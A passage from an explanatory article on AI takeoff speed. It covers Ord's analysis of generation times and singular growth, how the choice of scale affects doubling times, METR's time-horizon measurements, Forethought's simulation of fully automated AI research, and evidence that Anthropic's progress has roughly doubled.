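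The same thing happens with any quantity that rises more slowly than the one driving the loop. If a measure of AI abilities doubles once for every *k* doublings of software, its ratio is the software ratio raised to the power *k*. With *r* = 1.2 and λ = 1, a measure that doubles once for every six software doublings has a ratio of 2, and one that doubles once for every twelve has a ratio of 4. The same takeoff would therefore be fast by the second measure but slow by the software measure.

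More computing power could also raise the ratio, but the loop would then no longer depend on software alone. Davidson points out that if developers used twice as much computing power for each successive doubling, the ratio could double. With *r* = 1.2 and λ = 1, the ratio would rise from 1.12 to 2.24. A rapid increase in the data available to the AIs could have a similar effect.

Davidson expects this to matter mainly when the transition to AGI is quick. If the transition takes decades, developers will probably have moved most of the useful chips and data into AI research before AGI arrives, so they will have little left to add afterwards.

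## How cycle length and the choice of scale change the answer

Software progress can become infinite in the standard model because every gain immediately speeds up research. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a new AI before that AI can help design the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and shows that growth can't be singular (reach infinity at a finite date) unless the generation time shrinks towards zero.

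The answer also depends on the choice of scale, because AI capability has no agreed unit. The same progress can have steady doubling times in one unit and lengthening doubling times in another.

### Doubling time and generation time

Feedback between a microphone and its loudspeaker also builds in rounds. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to get back to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps of that length. The steps are too short to notice, and a continuous model describes the squeal well enough.

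In Ord's examples, a round of AI improvement takes decades if it replaces the current method of printing chips, months if it improves pretraining (the long first stage of training), and seconds if it redesigns the scaffolding around a model.

The doubling time depends on both the length of a round and how much it achieves:

doubling time = generation time / log₂(capability after the round / capability before it)

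A one-month round that doubles capability has a doubling time of one month, and so does a two-month round that quadruples it. Doubling times can therefore shrink because rounds achieve more or because rounds take less time, and these two changes have very different consequences.

Suppose first that every round takes 12 months and squares the AI's capability, which starts at 2.

| Round | Capability afterwards | Doubling time in months | Months since the start |
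|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 16 | 6 | 24 |
| 3 | 256 | 3 | 36 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1.5 | 48 |
| 5 | 4.3 billion | 0.75 | 60 |

The doubling time halves with every round and approaches zero, but capability never becomes infinite. Every round takes a year, because the second contains two doublings of six months each, the third contains four of three months each, and so on. Only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount.

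Now suppose the AI's capability starts at 1, and each round adds just 1 to it and takes half as long as the round before.

| Round | Length in months | Capability afterwards | Doubling time in months | Months since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 10.3 | 18 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 7.2 | 21 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 5 | 4.7 | 22.5 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 6 | 2.9 | 23.25 |
| Infinitely many | – | Infinite | – | 24 |

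After five rounds this AI is only six times as capable as at the start, while the one in the first table is two billion times as capable. Its doubling time has also fallen less. But infinitely many rounds fit within 24 months, so this case, unlike the first, has a singularity.

### Ord's theorem

Ord proves that growth in rounds is singular if and only if it meets two conditions:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
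- Capability eventually passes every finite level as the rounds continue.

If infinitely many rounds of improvement take a finite total time, and capability grows without limit over those rounds, then capability passes every level before that time ends. Both conditions are necessary. If the total time is infinite, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date, and their finite gains can't add up to infinity. If capability has an upper limit, even infinitely many rounds won't take it past that limit.

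Exceeding one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for missing the other. The generation time must also approach zero quickly enough for the total time to be finite. If the *n*th round takes 12/*n* months, the rounds last 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months, and eventually become arbitrarily short. Yet the first 100 take about five years, the first million take about 14 years, and the total grows without limit. There is therefore no singularity, even if each round multiplies capability by 2 to the power of its current level. If the rounds shrink slightly faster, in proportion to 1/*n*^1.01, there is a singularity even if the *n*th round adds only 1/*n* to capability.

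The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed an early model of this kind in 1985. If AI did the work of doubling computer speeds, each doubling would make the AI work twice as fast and halve the time to the next doubling, which leads to a singularity. The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that speeds needn't grow exponentially for this to happen. A singularity still follows if the *n*th generation of machines is *n*² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only *n* times as fast.

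### Accelerating growth without a singularity

Even without rounds, growth can accelerate forever without becoming infinite. The standard formula makes the growth rate depend on a power of capability, so any lasting acceleration leads to a singularity. Ord points out that other formulas don't have this property. For example, the growth rate could be proportional to the logarithm of capability. That could happen if capability means the number of AI researchers and each gets slightly more productive as the population grows, because they learn from one another's work. Capability would then grow doubly exponentially, as in the squaring example, which is faster than any exponential but finite at every date.

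In a continuous model, growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity is a narrow case, because small changes to the formula can turn it into exponential growth or a singularity. If growth happens in discrete rounds, accelerating growth normally has this result, unless the rounds also get shorter quickly, towards zero length.

Ord gives the example of a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after that. This is super-exponential, and it may look like the start of a singularity. But if the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, capability after *t* months is roughly

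e^(0.05*t*²)

The first five doublings take about 3.7, 1.5, 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9 months. The ratio of each doubling time to the next starts at 2.4 and falls towards 1. A hundred doublings take about three years and ten thousand take about 31 years, and the total time grows without limit as doublings accumulate.

A measure that grows by 11%, then 12.5%, then 14% in successive months fits a curve in which the growth rate is proportional to capability itself. On that curve, growth reaches 100% in the ninth month and capability becomes infinite at the end of the tenth, although the early figures look much less dramatic than those in the previous example.

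No finite set of measurements can therefore settle whether growth is singular. The answer depends on what happens at capability levels nobody has reached yet. Ord still thinks evidence of accelerating returns supports an explosion, but only to a limited degree, especially since measurements of AI capability are rough and a small error near the borderline can reverse the forecast.

The difference between singular growth and other super-exponential growth may not matter much in practice. Real growth will reach some limit either way, and in the squaring example AI improves by a factor of two billion in five years without a singularity. It matters more how short the rounds can get and how much AI improves before they stop shortening.

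### When rounds can't get any shorter

Ord thinks generation times almost certainly have a minimum. Some loops take seconds, but they improve only a small part of the system. An AI that keeps rewriting its own scaffolding will probably run out of useful changes if the underlying model stays the same.

Training is the clearest example of a slow step. Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or more. In the earlier example of a software singularity, software improved a thousandfold in 6.3 months. Only two three-month runs fit in that time, so each would have to improve software about 32-fold.

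Developers can get around this by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training run, or by using more efficient training to reach a given level of capability sooner. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go, and that there is no direct evidence on how much slow steps would hold progress back.

If generation times do have a minimum, and each round multiplies capability by the same factor, Ord expects growth to pass through four phases:

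1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so growth is super-exponential.
3. The rounds stop getting shorter. Growth is exponential again, but at a much faster machine pace.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

For example, suppose each round doubles capability, the first takes six months, and each later round is 10% shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. The doubling-time ratio is 1.11 for the first 50 months, during which capability grows by a factor of about 130,000. After that the ratio is 1, so growth is no longer accelerating, even though AI is improving faster than at any earlier time.

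If each round instead adds a fixed amount to capability, a minimum round length has a much bigger effect. In the example where rounds halve in length, suppose they can't get shorter than a day. Capability is about 10 after 24 months and then rises by 1 a day, so reaching 1,000 takes almost three more years.

The ceiling in the last phase may be lower than the highest intelligence physically possible. The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best computer physics allows, and the available training data may leave out skills that nobody has written down.

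Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). A company whose generations are getting shorter is in a different position from one whose generations achieve more without getting shorter, even if their doubling times are the same.

### The same progress on different scales

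To measure speed, we need a scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement. Temperature has one, since a rise of one degree Celsius is the same increase anywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no such scale. A benchmark can show that one AI is better than another but not by how much, so we can't use it to tell whether progress is exponential or slowing down.

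In chess, a gain of about 120 points in Elo rating doubles a player's odds of beating a given opponent. If a program gains 120 points a year, its rating grows linearly while its odds grow exponentially. Ord notes that people often describe chess programs as improving only linearly, although the odds are just as reasonable a measure.

The doubling-time ratio depends on the scale. The program's odds double every year, so the ratio is 1 and progress looks steady. But if its rating starts at 1,200, the rating takes ten years to double and another 20 to double again, so the ratio is 0.5 and progress seems to be slowing down.

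A rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, apart from some arbitrary constants. Taking the logarithm always makes the numbers grow more slowly, but it can make a takeoff look more sudden. Suppose successive doublings of capability take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and so on. The number of doublings completed so far is the logarithm of capability. It rises

- from 1 to 2 in 6 months;
- from 2 to 4 in 4.5 months;
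- from 4 to 8 in 1.4 months;
- from 8 to 16 in less than three days.

On the original scale, every ratio is 2, which is slow by Davidson's threshold. Switching to the logarithmic scale changes the ratios to 1.3, 3.2 and 15, the last of which is very fast.

On both scales, capability becomes infinite after 24 months, because when a quantity grows without limit, its logarithm does too, by the same date. More generally, two measures give the same date for a singularity whenever neither can go to infinity without the other. Whether growth is super-exponential depends much more on the scale, since the same progress can be quadratic in time on one scale and exponential on another.

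Measures of different things can still give different results. Efficiency could become infinite while general ability stays finite, because some tasks may need more than unlimited computation. Much recent progress comes from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. Ord suggests that AI might stop improving at tasks without checkable answers, however efficient it became.

### How METR's time horizon works

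The best-known scale for AI progress is METR's time horizon, which measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) timed people on a set of mostly software tasks and had AI systems attempt the same ones. An AI's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which it succeeds about half the time. The AI may take much more or less time than the person did.

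"Half the time" is an average over quite different tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Kwa, West and colleagues found that the horizon of the best AI systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) got about the same long-run figure, 196 days, after enlarging the set of tasks, but growth has been faster in recent years. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

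The current doubling time is about four months. METR released an updated plot in November 2026, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

The longest horizons are hard to measure because doing so requires tasks that the best AI systems often fail. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. With the enlarged task set, METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

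The November update adds tasks that would take people much longer and tasks that are more open-ended. Even so, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

### What a doubling of the horizon means

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. A plausible systematic error could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time.

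An error that grows over time would change the doubling time. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. If these findings are right, the benchmark overstates both how good AI is at real work and how fast it is improving.

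Equal multiples of the horizon also don't represent equal improvements. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) uses results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how hard each task was for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take 30, but rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

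This makes the time horizon a doubtful basis for a doubling-time ratio. If horizons doubled at a constant pace, progress measured by difficulty would be slow while the horizons passed through the flat stretch and faster afterwards.

### An infinite time horizon

An AI's time horizon could become infinite without its intelligence being unlimited. Ord compares the time horizon to the mean time between failures, an engineering measure of how long a machine runs on average before it fails. This is infinite for a machine that never fails, but that only means the machine is perfectly reliable.

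A simplified model shows how this could happen. Suppose an AI has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of human work. Its time horizon is then

horizon in hours = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − chance of a mistake per hour)

Suppose also that the chance starts at 10% and falls by one percentage point a month.

| Month | Success on one-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 6.6 hours |
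| 5 | 95% | 13.5 hours |
| 8 | 98% | 34 hours |
| 9 | 99% | 69 hours |
| 10 | 100% | Infinite |

The horizon takes about five months to double, then about two and a half, and reaches infinity in the tenth month. Success on one-hour tasks rises in a straight line and stops at 100%. The infinity comes entirely from the choice of measure. Physicists call this a coordinate singularity. Early descriptions of black holes had one at the black hole's edge, and it later turned out to be a product of the mathematics.

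An AI with an infinite METR horizon could do tasks of any length if they were the kinds METR tests. It might still be unable to learn continually, or from as few examples as a person does. Another AI could also solve harder problems of the same kind, or solve them with much less computing power.

AI systems could reach an infinite horizon on software tasks and still do poorly at other work. In the November update, according to Newsroom America, METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

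It also wouldn't shorten the rounds of AI improvement, since the horizon measures how long a task an AI can handle, not how quickly the AI works.

### A constant speed-up

A tenfold speed-up is the same on every scale, because it changes only the dates at which AI reaches each level. If a chess program starts making ten years of progress in one, its rating rises by 1,200 points a year instead of 120, and its odds of beating a given opponent double every five weeks instead of every year.

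Ord warns that a constant tenfold speed-up in AI research would be dangerous even without a singularity. AI would advance as much each year as it would in a decade at the human pace, while safety research and public debate might move little faster than before. If progress was already exponential, the doubling-time ratio would return to 1 once the new pace was established.

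## How many years of past progress fit into one year

A speed-up multiple is the current rate of AI progress divided by the rate in some earlier period. If a company now makes in six months the progress that used to take it a year, the multiple is 2, and two years of progress at the earlier rate fit into one calendar year.

The measure needs an earlier period to compare with and an assumption about how progress would have continued from there. Nobody knows when today's AI systems would have arrived if progress had continued at the old pace, so anyone using the measure has to estimate that date by extending the old trend.

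### Jumps measured in years

Years of earlier progress were already the unit in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a search for sudden jumps in the history of technology. In its worked example, a technology improves by 2 units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago. A new invention takes it to 800. That is 200 units, or 100 years of progress, in five years, so the invention came 95 years early. In general,

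size of jump = progress since the last record / earlier yearly rate − years since the last record

AI Impacts calls a jump equal to 10 to 100 years of past progress moderate and anything longer large. The first nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per kilogram of explosive, though not clearly ahead in energy per dollar. The 1858 telegraph cable was 2,085 years ahead in the speed of sending a message across the Atlantic. The collection so far includes no such jump in AI. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that drew many researchers to neural networks, was less than ten years ahead in error rate, and ratings of the best chess programs contained no ten-year jump between 1984 and 2018.

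The size of a jump depends heavily on the curve fitted to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, in which the growth rate itself rises.

A jump is also different from a lasting change of pace, although a lasting change can begin with a jump. In 1987, a new material raised the record temperature for superconductivity by 140 years' worth of progress. The record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year, 14 times the earlier rate of 0.41. The Fairey Delta 2 aircraft of 1956 was only 19 years ahead of the trend in airspeed, but the record then rose by 129 mph a year, 8 times the earlier rate of 16.

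A faster pace needn't last. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* describes the Pyramid of Djoser as the start of faster growth in building height. The Egyptians built several taller pyramids soon afterwards, but then nobody built anything taller than the tallest of these for nearly four thousand years.

### Simulating a company where AI does all the research

Forethought's August 2025 simulation, by Davidson and Tom Houlden, estimates how high the multiple could go for AI. It starts when AI takes over all the research at an AI company, and compares progress after that with the pace of 2020–2024. It holds computing power fixed and has four inputs.

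| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research (*r*) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the best possible software, in years of earlier progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Returns to parallel labour (*p*) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The last input, *p*, is how many times the pace doubles when the number of researchers doubles. At 0.3, twice as many researchers make software improve only 23% faster, partly because they duplicate each other's work and partly because they share the same chips for experiments.

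The initial speed-up comes from having 900 times as much research labour (30 AIs for each human researcher, thinking 30 times as fast). Forethought estimated the effect in several ways:

- Five AI researchers, asked outright, gave answers from 2 to 20 for overall progress, with a geometric mean of 5. Since software had supplied about half of earlier progress and chips no longer contribute, that means software has to improve 10 times as fast.
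- The same researchers gave higher answers when asked about separate sources of speed-up, such as having fewer bugs. These add up to a factor of 28 for software.
- A simple economic model gives 15. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 2.8, having each think 30 times as fast multiplies it by 5.5, and the two effects multiply together.

The median of 8 is lower than all three. Forethought chose it out of caution, and because weaker AI will have found many of the easier improvements by then.

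The distance to the best possible software is much more speculative. A person's lifetime of learning takes roughly 10²⁴ operations. If the first AI able to do all the research takes 10²⁸ to train, its training is 10,000 times less efficient than human learning, though Forethought's range is 100 to a million times, or 2 to 6 factors of ten. Human learning is also far from ideal. The brain has about 100 trillion connections but takes in perhaps a billion data points in 30 years, most of them irrelevant to any particular job. Forethought guesses that better data and learning algorithms could add another 4 to 10 factors of ten. The total is 6 to 16 factors of ten, which equals 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate of about tenfold growth in effective compute per year.

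A run of the simulation goes like this:

1. Draw a value for each of the four inputs.
2. Divide the recent doubling time of software (three months) by the initial speed-up.
3. Let software double, and move the clock forward by that doubling time.
4. Calculate the next doubling time, which is the current one × 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)).
5. Lower *r* by a fixed amount to allow for the limit on software, and go back to the third step.

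At the old pace, software doubled four times a year and supplied half of all progress, so one year of overall progress is worth eight software doublings. With every input at its median, the run looks like this:

| Years of earlier progress completed | Months since the start | Length of the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 11 days |
| 1 | 2.7 | 9 days |
| 2 | 5.0 | 9 days |
| 3 | 7.3 | 10 days |
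| 4 | 10.3 | 14 days |
| 5 | 15.0 | 27 days |

Progress accelerates gently for the first 15 doublings, until *r* drops below 1, and then slows down. The first year contains about 4.4 years of earlier progress. Most of that comes from the initial speed-up, and very little from the acceleration afterwards.

Forethought ran the simulation many times with different inputs and got these probabilities:

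| Progress completed | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

There is about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. Forethought says to trust these estimates to one significant figure at most. For comparison, three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT from OpenAI's o3.

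The multiple depends on the length of the period it covers. Forethought thinks progress won't be 30 times as fast over a whole year without a fundamentally new approach to AI, because software would have to improve by 30 orders of magnitude. But ten years of progress in four months is also 30 times the old pace, and that has a 12% chance in the simulation.

The simulation holds computing power fixed, which makes its results too low. It also assumes that each doubling of effective compute will improve AI as much as it has in the past, which may make them too high. Forethought also simulated developers having to retrain each new model from scratch, and AI taking over the research gradually. Neither changed the overall results much.

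### Twice as fast at Anthropic

Measurements now exist for the period before full automation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to tasks with clear criteria for success. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

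According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for the assessment, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR fitted one straight line to the scores before October 2025 and a steeper one to the scores since. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) gives the recent trend as 29 points a year. METR puts it at 1.9 times the earlier trend, which was therefore about 15 points a year.

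The statistical uncertainty around 1.9 runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that adding the latest unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With only the public models, someone could argue that Anthropic's pace never changed and that Claude Mythos, a much more capable model it announced in April 2026, was a single jump. That is hard to argue once the internal models are included. But dprkay finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the scores quite well.

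METR guesses that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. AI can't yet on its own make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, so most of its effect so far must come from helping people.

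Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say what kinds of evidence were missing. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR itself couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

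### Twice as fast as what?

When METR included models from every developer, the multiple fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because earlier scores understated how good Anthropic's models were, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

nostalgebraist (2024) offers a more sceptical explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of comments begun that year. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training that OpenAI got a year earlier. OpenAI's progress on the public index roughly doubled in pace during 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up until late 2025, when its pace also roughly doubled. Nobody attributed OpenAI's change to AI doing research, because the AI systems of 2024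 weren't good enough.

The multiple depends on whose past pace is used as the baseline. In an invented example, OpenAI's score rises by 10 points a year until mid-2024 and by 20 afterwards, while Anthropic's rises by 12 until late 2025 and by 24 afterwards. Anthropic's multiple is 2 compared with its own earlier pace, but only 1.2 compared with the pace OpenAI had already reached.

Other data suggest that the pace of progress varied during the baseline period. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, found that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models. If the pace changed partway through the period, the average is a poor estimate of the pace before or after the change.

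METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI might answer nostalgebraist's objection, but Anthropic redacted them. We can't tell the two explanations apart from the public scores alone, because reasoning training and AI assistance would both make scores rise faster. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic really is progressing about twice as fast as before, but for a reason that doesn't feed back on itself.

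### From 2 to 1.7, and from 2 to 10

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimate from METR's figures that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. The 80% can be turned into a multiple in two ways. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra pace, the result is 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8. If AI and everything else each multiply the pace, the result is

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

and the other causes contribute 2^0.2, or about 1.15. The second calculation matches their 1.7. The difference between the two is trivial next to METR's range of 1.3 to 3.

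The figure still surprised them, because less than three months earlier they had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November 2026 below 4%, even in their most aggressive forecast.

Making overall progress twice as fast requires speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate:

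- **From overall progress to software.** AI companies also make progress by using more computing power, and that part hasn't sped up. If software supplied half of earlier progress, it must now improve three times as fast, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If it supplied two-thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for anything from 2 to 3.
- **From software to labour.** Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in software, which gives 4 to 9.
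- **Harder problems.** Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more and more labour. This brings Cotra's rough estimate for today to 10.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes in the outside world, which helps far more than having ten times as many colleagues. With Forethought's median inputs, software improves 3.2 times as fast if researchers think ten times as fast, but only twice as fast if there are ten times as many of them.

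### Anthropic's threshold

A speed-up multiple is also part of Anthropic's safety policy. By Cotra's account, the version in force since July 2026 sets two conditions for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI":

- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

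The words "or expects" mean that the company can meet the threshold before the measured multiple reaches 2, and Anthropic says it did. In early November, Anthropic said in its filing for a stock market listing only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November 2026, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

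Cotra had concluded from METR's assessment a few days earlier that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic may have crossed it even earlier, since METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models the company had on 15 July were past its early warning threshold. METR agrees, though, that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

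In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a multiple of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

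No current measurement can distinguish a multiple of 1.97, which is below the threshold, from one of 2.03, which is above it. Allowing expectations to count is sensible because a company that waited for conclusive measurements would probably be well past the threshold by the time it had them. But it also leaves a lot to the company's judgment, because expectations are even harder for outsiders to check than redacted measurements.

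### Counting activity

AI companies publish many figures that sound like speed-up multiples but measure how much work AI does, not how fast AI improves. One is the share of Anthropic's research and development work that Claude leads, which reached 26% in August. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites another from OpenAI, where the tenth of researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 of internal coding agents a day at the beginning of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August.

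Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, keep the extent of automation separate from its effects on progress and on people's ability to oversee the research. They propose 14 metrics, which they recommend using together because each has its own weaknesses. Those that track the extent of automation include:

- how researchers divide their time;
- how many researchers the company employs;
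- how it divides its computing power between activities;
- how much of its research spending goes on capital such as chips, rather than on staff.

To learn about progress itself, companies could run randomized trials that compare people with AI systems, or ask staff how much more productive AI makes them. Chan and colleagues also want companies to measure safety research and capabilities research separately, because a multiple of 2 for the company as a whole could hide a multiple of 3 for capabilities and 1 for safety. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between the two, but according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped this part midway through, before METR reached a conclusion.

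The share of work AI does doesn't determine how much it speeds up progress. AI could write half of a company's code with little effect on progress if writing code wasn't the bottleneck. According to Alphabet, AI already generates half of new code at Google. AI could also do a small share of the work and still speed everything up by removing the main bottleneck.

These figures need careful interpretation, as the volume of code shows. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. This doesn't mean they did 8 times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. Kwa (2026) tried several standard economic models of how coding and other work combine, and in all of them AI coding agents had made researchers more than twice as productive. This result assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used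 to be, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. By Cotra's calculation, doubling researchers' productivity would not be nearly enough to double overall progress.

Surveys of staff are easier to run but not much more reliable. METR (2026) reviewed one that Anthropic had used in February to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them, and noted that its own earlier research had found people poor at answering such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, METR thought the argument overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

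### The pace at the end of the year

Even a perfectly measured multiple doesn't show whether progress is still accelerating. Suppose a company makes two years of earlier progress in one year. That could happen in at least three ways:

| What happened during the year | Pace at the end of the year | Progress in the next year if the pattern continues |
|---|---|---|
| One jump worth a year of progress, with the usual pace otherwise | 1 times the old pace | 1 year's worth |
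| The pace doubled at the start and stayed there | 2 times | 2 years' worth |
| The pace rose evenly from 1 to 3 times the old pace | 3 times | 4 years' worth |

The average multiple is 2 in every row, so telling the rows apart requires measuring the pace several times within the year. That is difficult when a company finishes only a few major models in that time and each score is uncertain.

A moving baseline can also cause confusion. METR compares the present with a fixed period that ended in October 2025. Patel describes the result as twice the pace of a year ago, which is close enough for now but will mean something different later. If the pace doubles every year, comparing it with the previous year always gives 2, while comparing it with the fixed period gives 2, then 4, then 8. If the pace doubles once and then holds steady, the comparison with the fixed period stays at 2 and the comparison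 with the previous year falls to 1. A report of "twice as fast" in 2027 could therefore describe steady progress if the baseline is fixed, or rapid acceleration if the baseline is the previous year.

Davidson (2026) draws a similar distinction in *Updates from METR report*. He takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research soon, because AI is better at research, and improving faster, than he had realized. But he takes them as only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating with computing power held fixed. A doubled pace of progress rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would cancel almost any gain from extra labour. The shortage could still become serious at 5 or 10 times the original pace, though, and finding some better algorithms may require training on more chips than anyone has used before.

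## Evidence on whether each doubling is getting shorter

Even if the pace of AI progress has doubled, it might not keep accelerating once AI does the research on a fixed number of chips. In the standard model, whether it does depends on *r*, the number of times AI software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of software takes less time than the last. Most published estimates are a little above 1, with ranges that extend below it.

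### Estimating *r* from past progress

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI takes over research by looking at what people have achieved. If software and research input have both grown at steady rates,

*r* = growth rate of software / growth rate of research input

For example, if software doubles every nine months and the number of researchers doubles every twelve, software doubles 1.33 times for each doubling of researchers, so *r* is 1.33.

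Studies usually measure software by how much computing power it takes to reach a fixed level of performance, and research input by the number of researchers. Epoch AI counted the researchers working in computer vision and estimated an *r* of 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. A headcount doesn't account for researchers' ability, so if a field grows by hiring less able people, its true research input grows more slowly than the headcount and the true *r* is higher than the estimate.

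Forethought collected Epoch AI's figures for several other fields. Tadepalli lists two later estimates from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

| Field | *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimization) | 1.1 | – |
| Computer vision, Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
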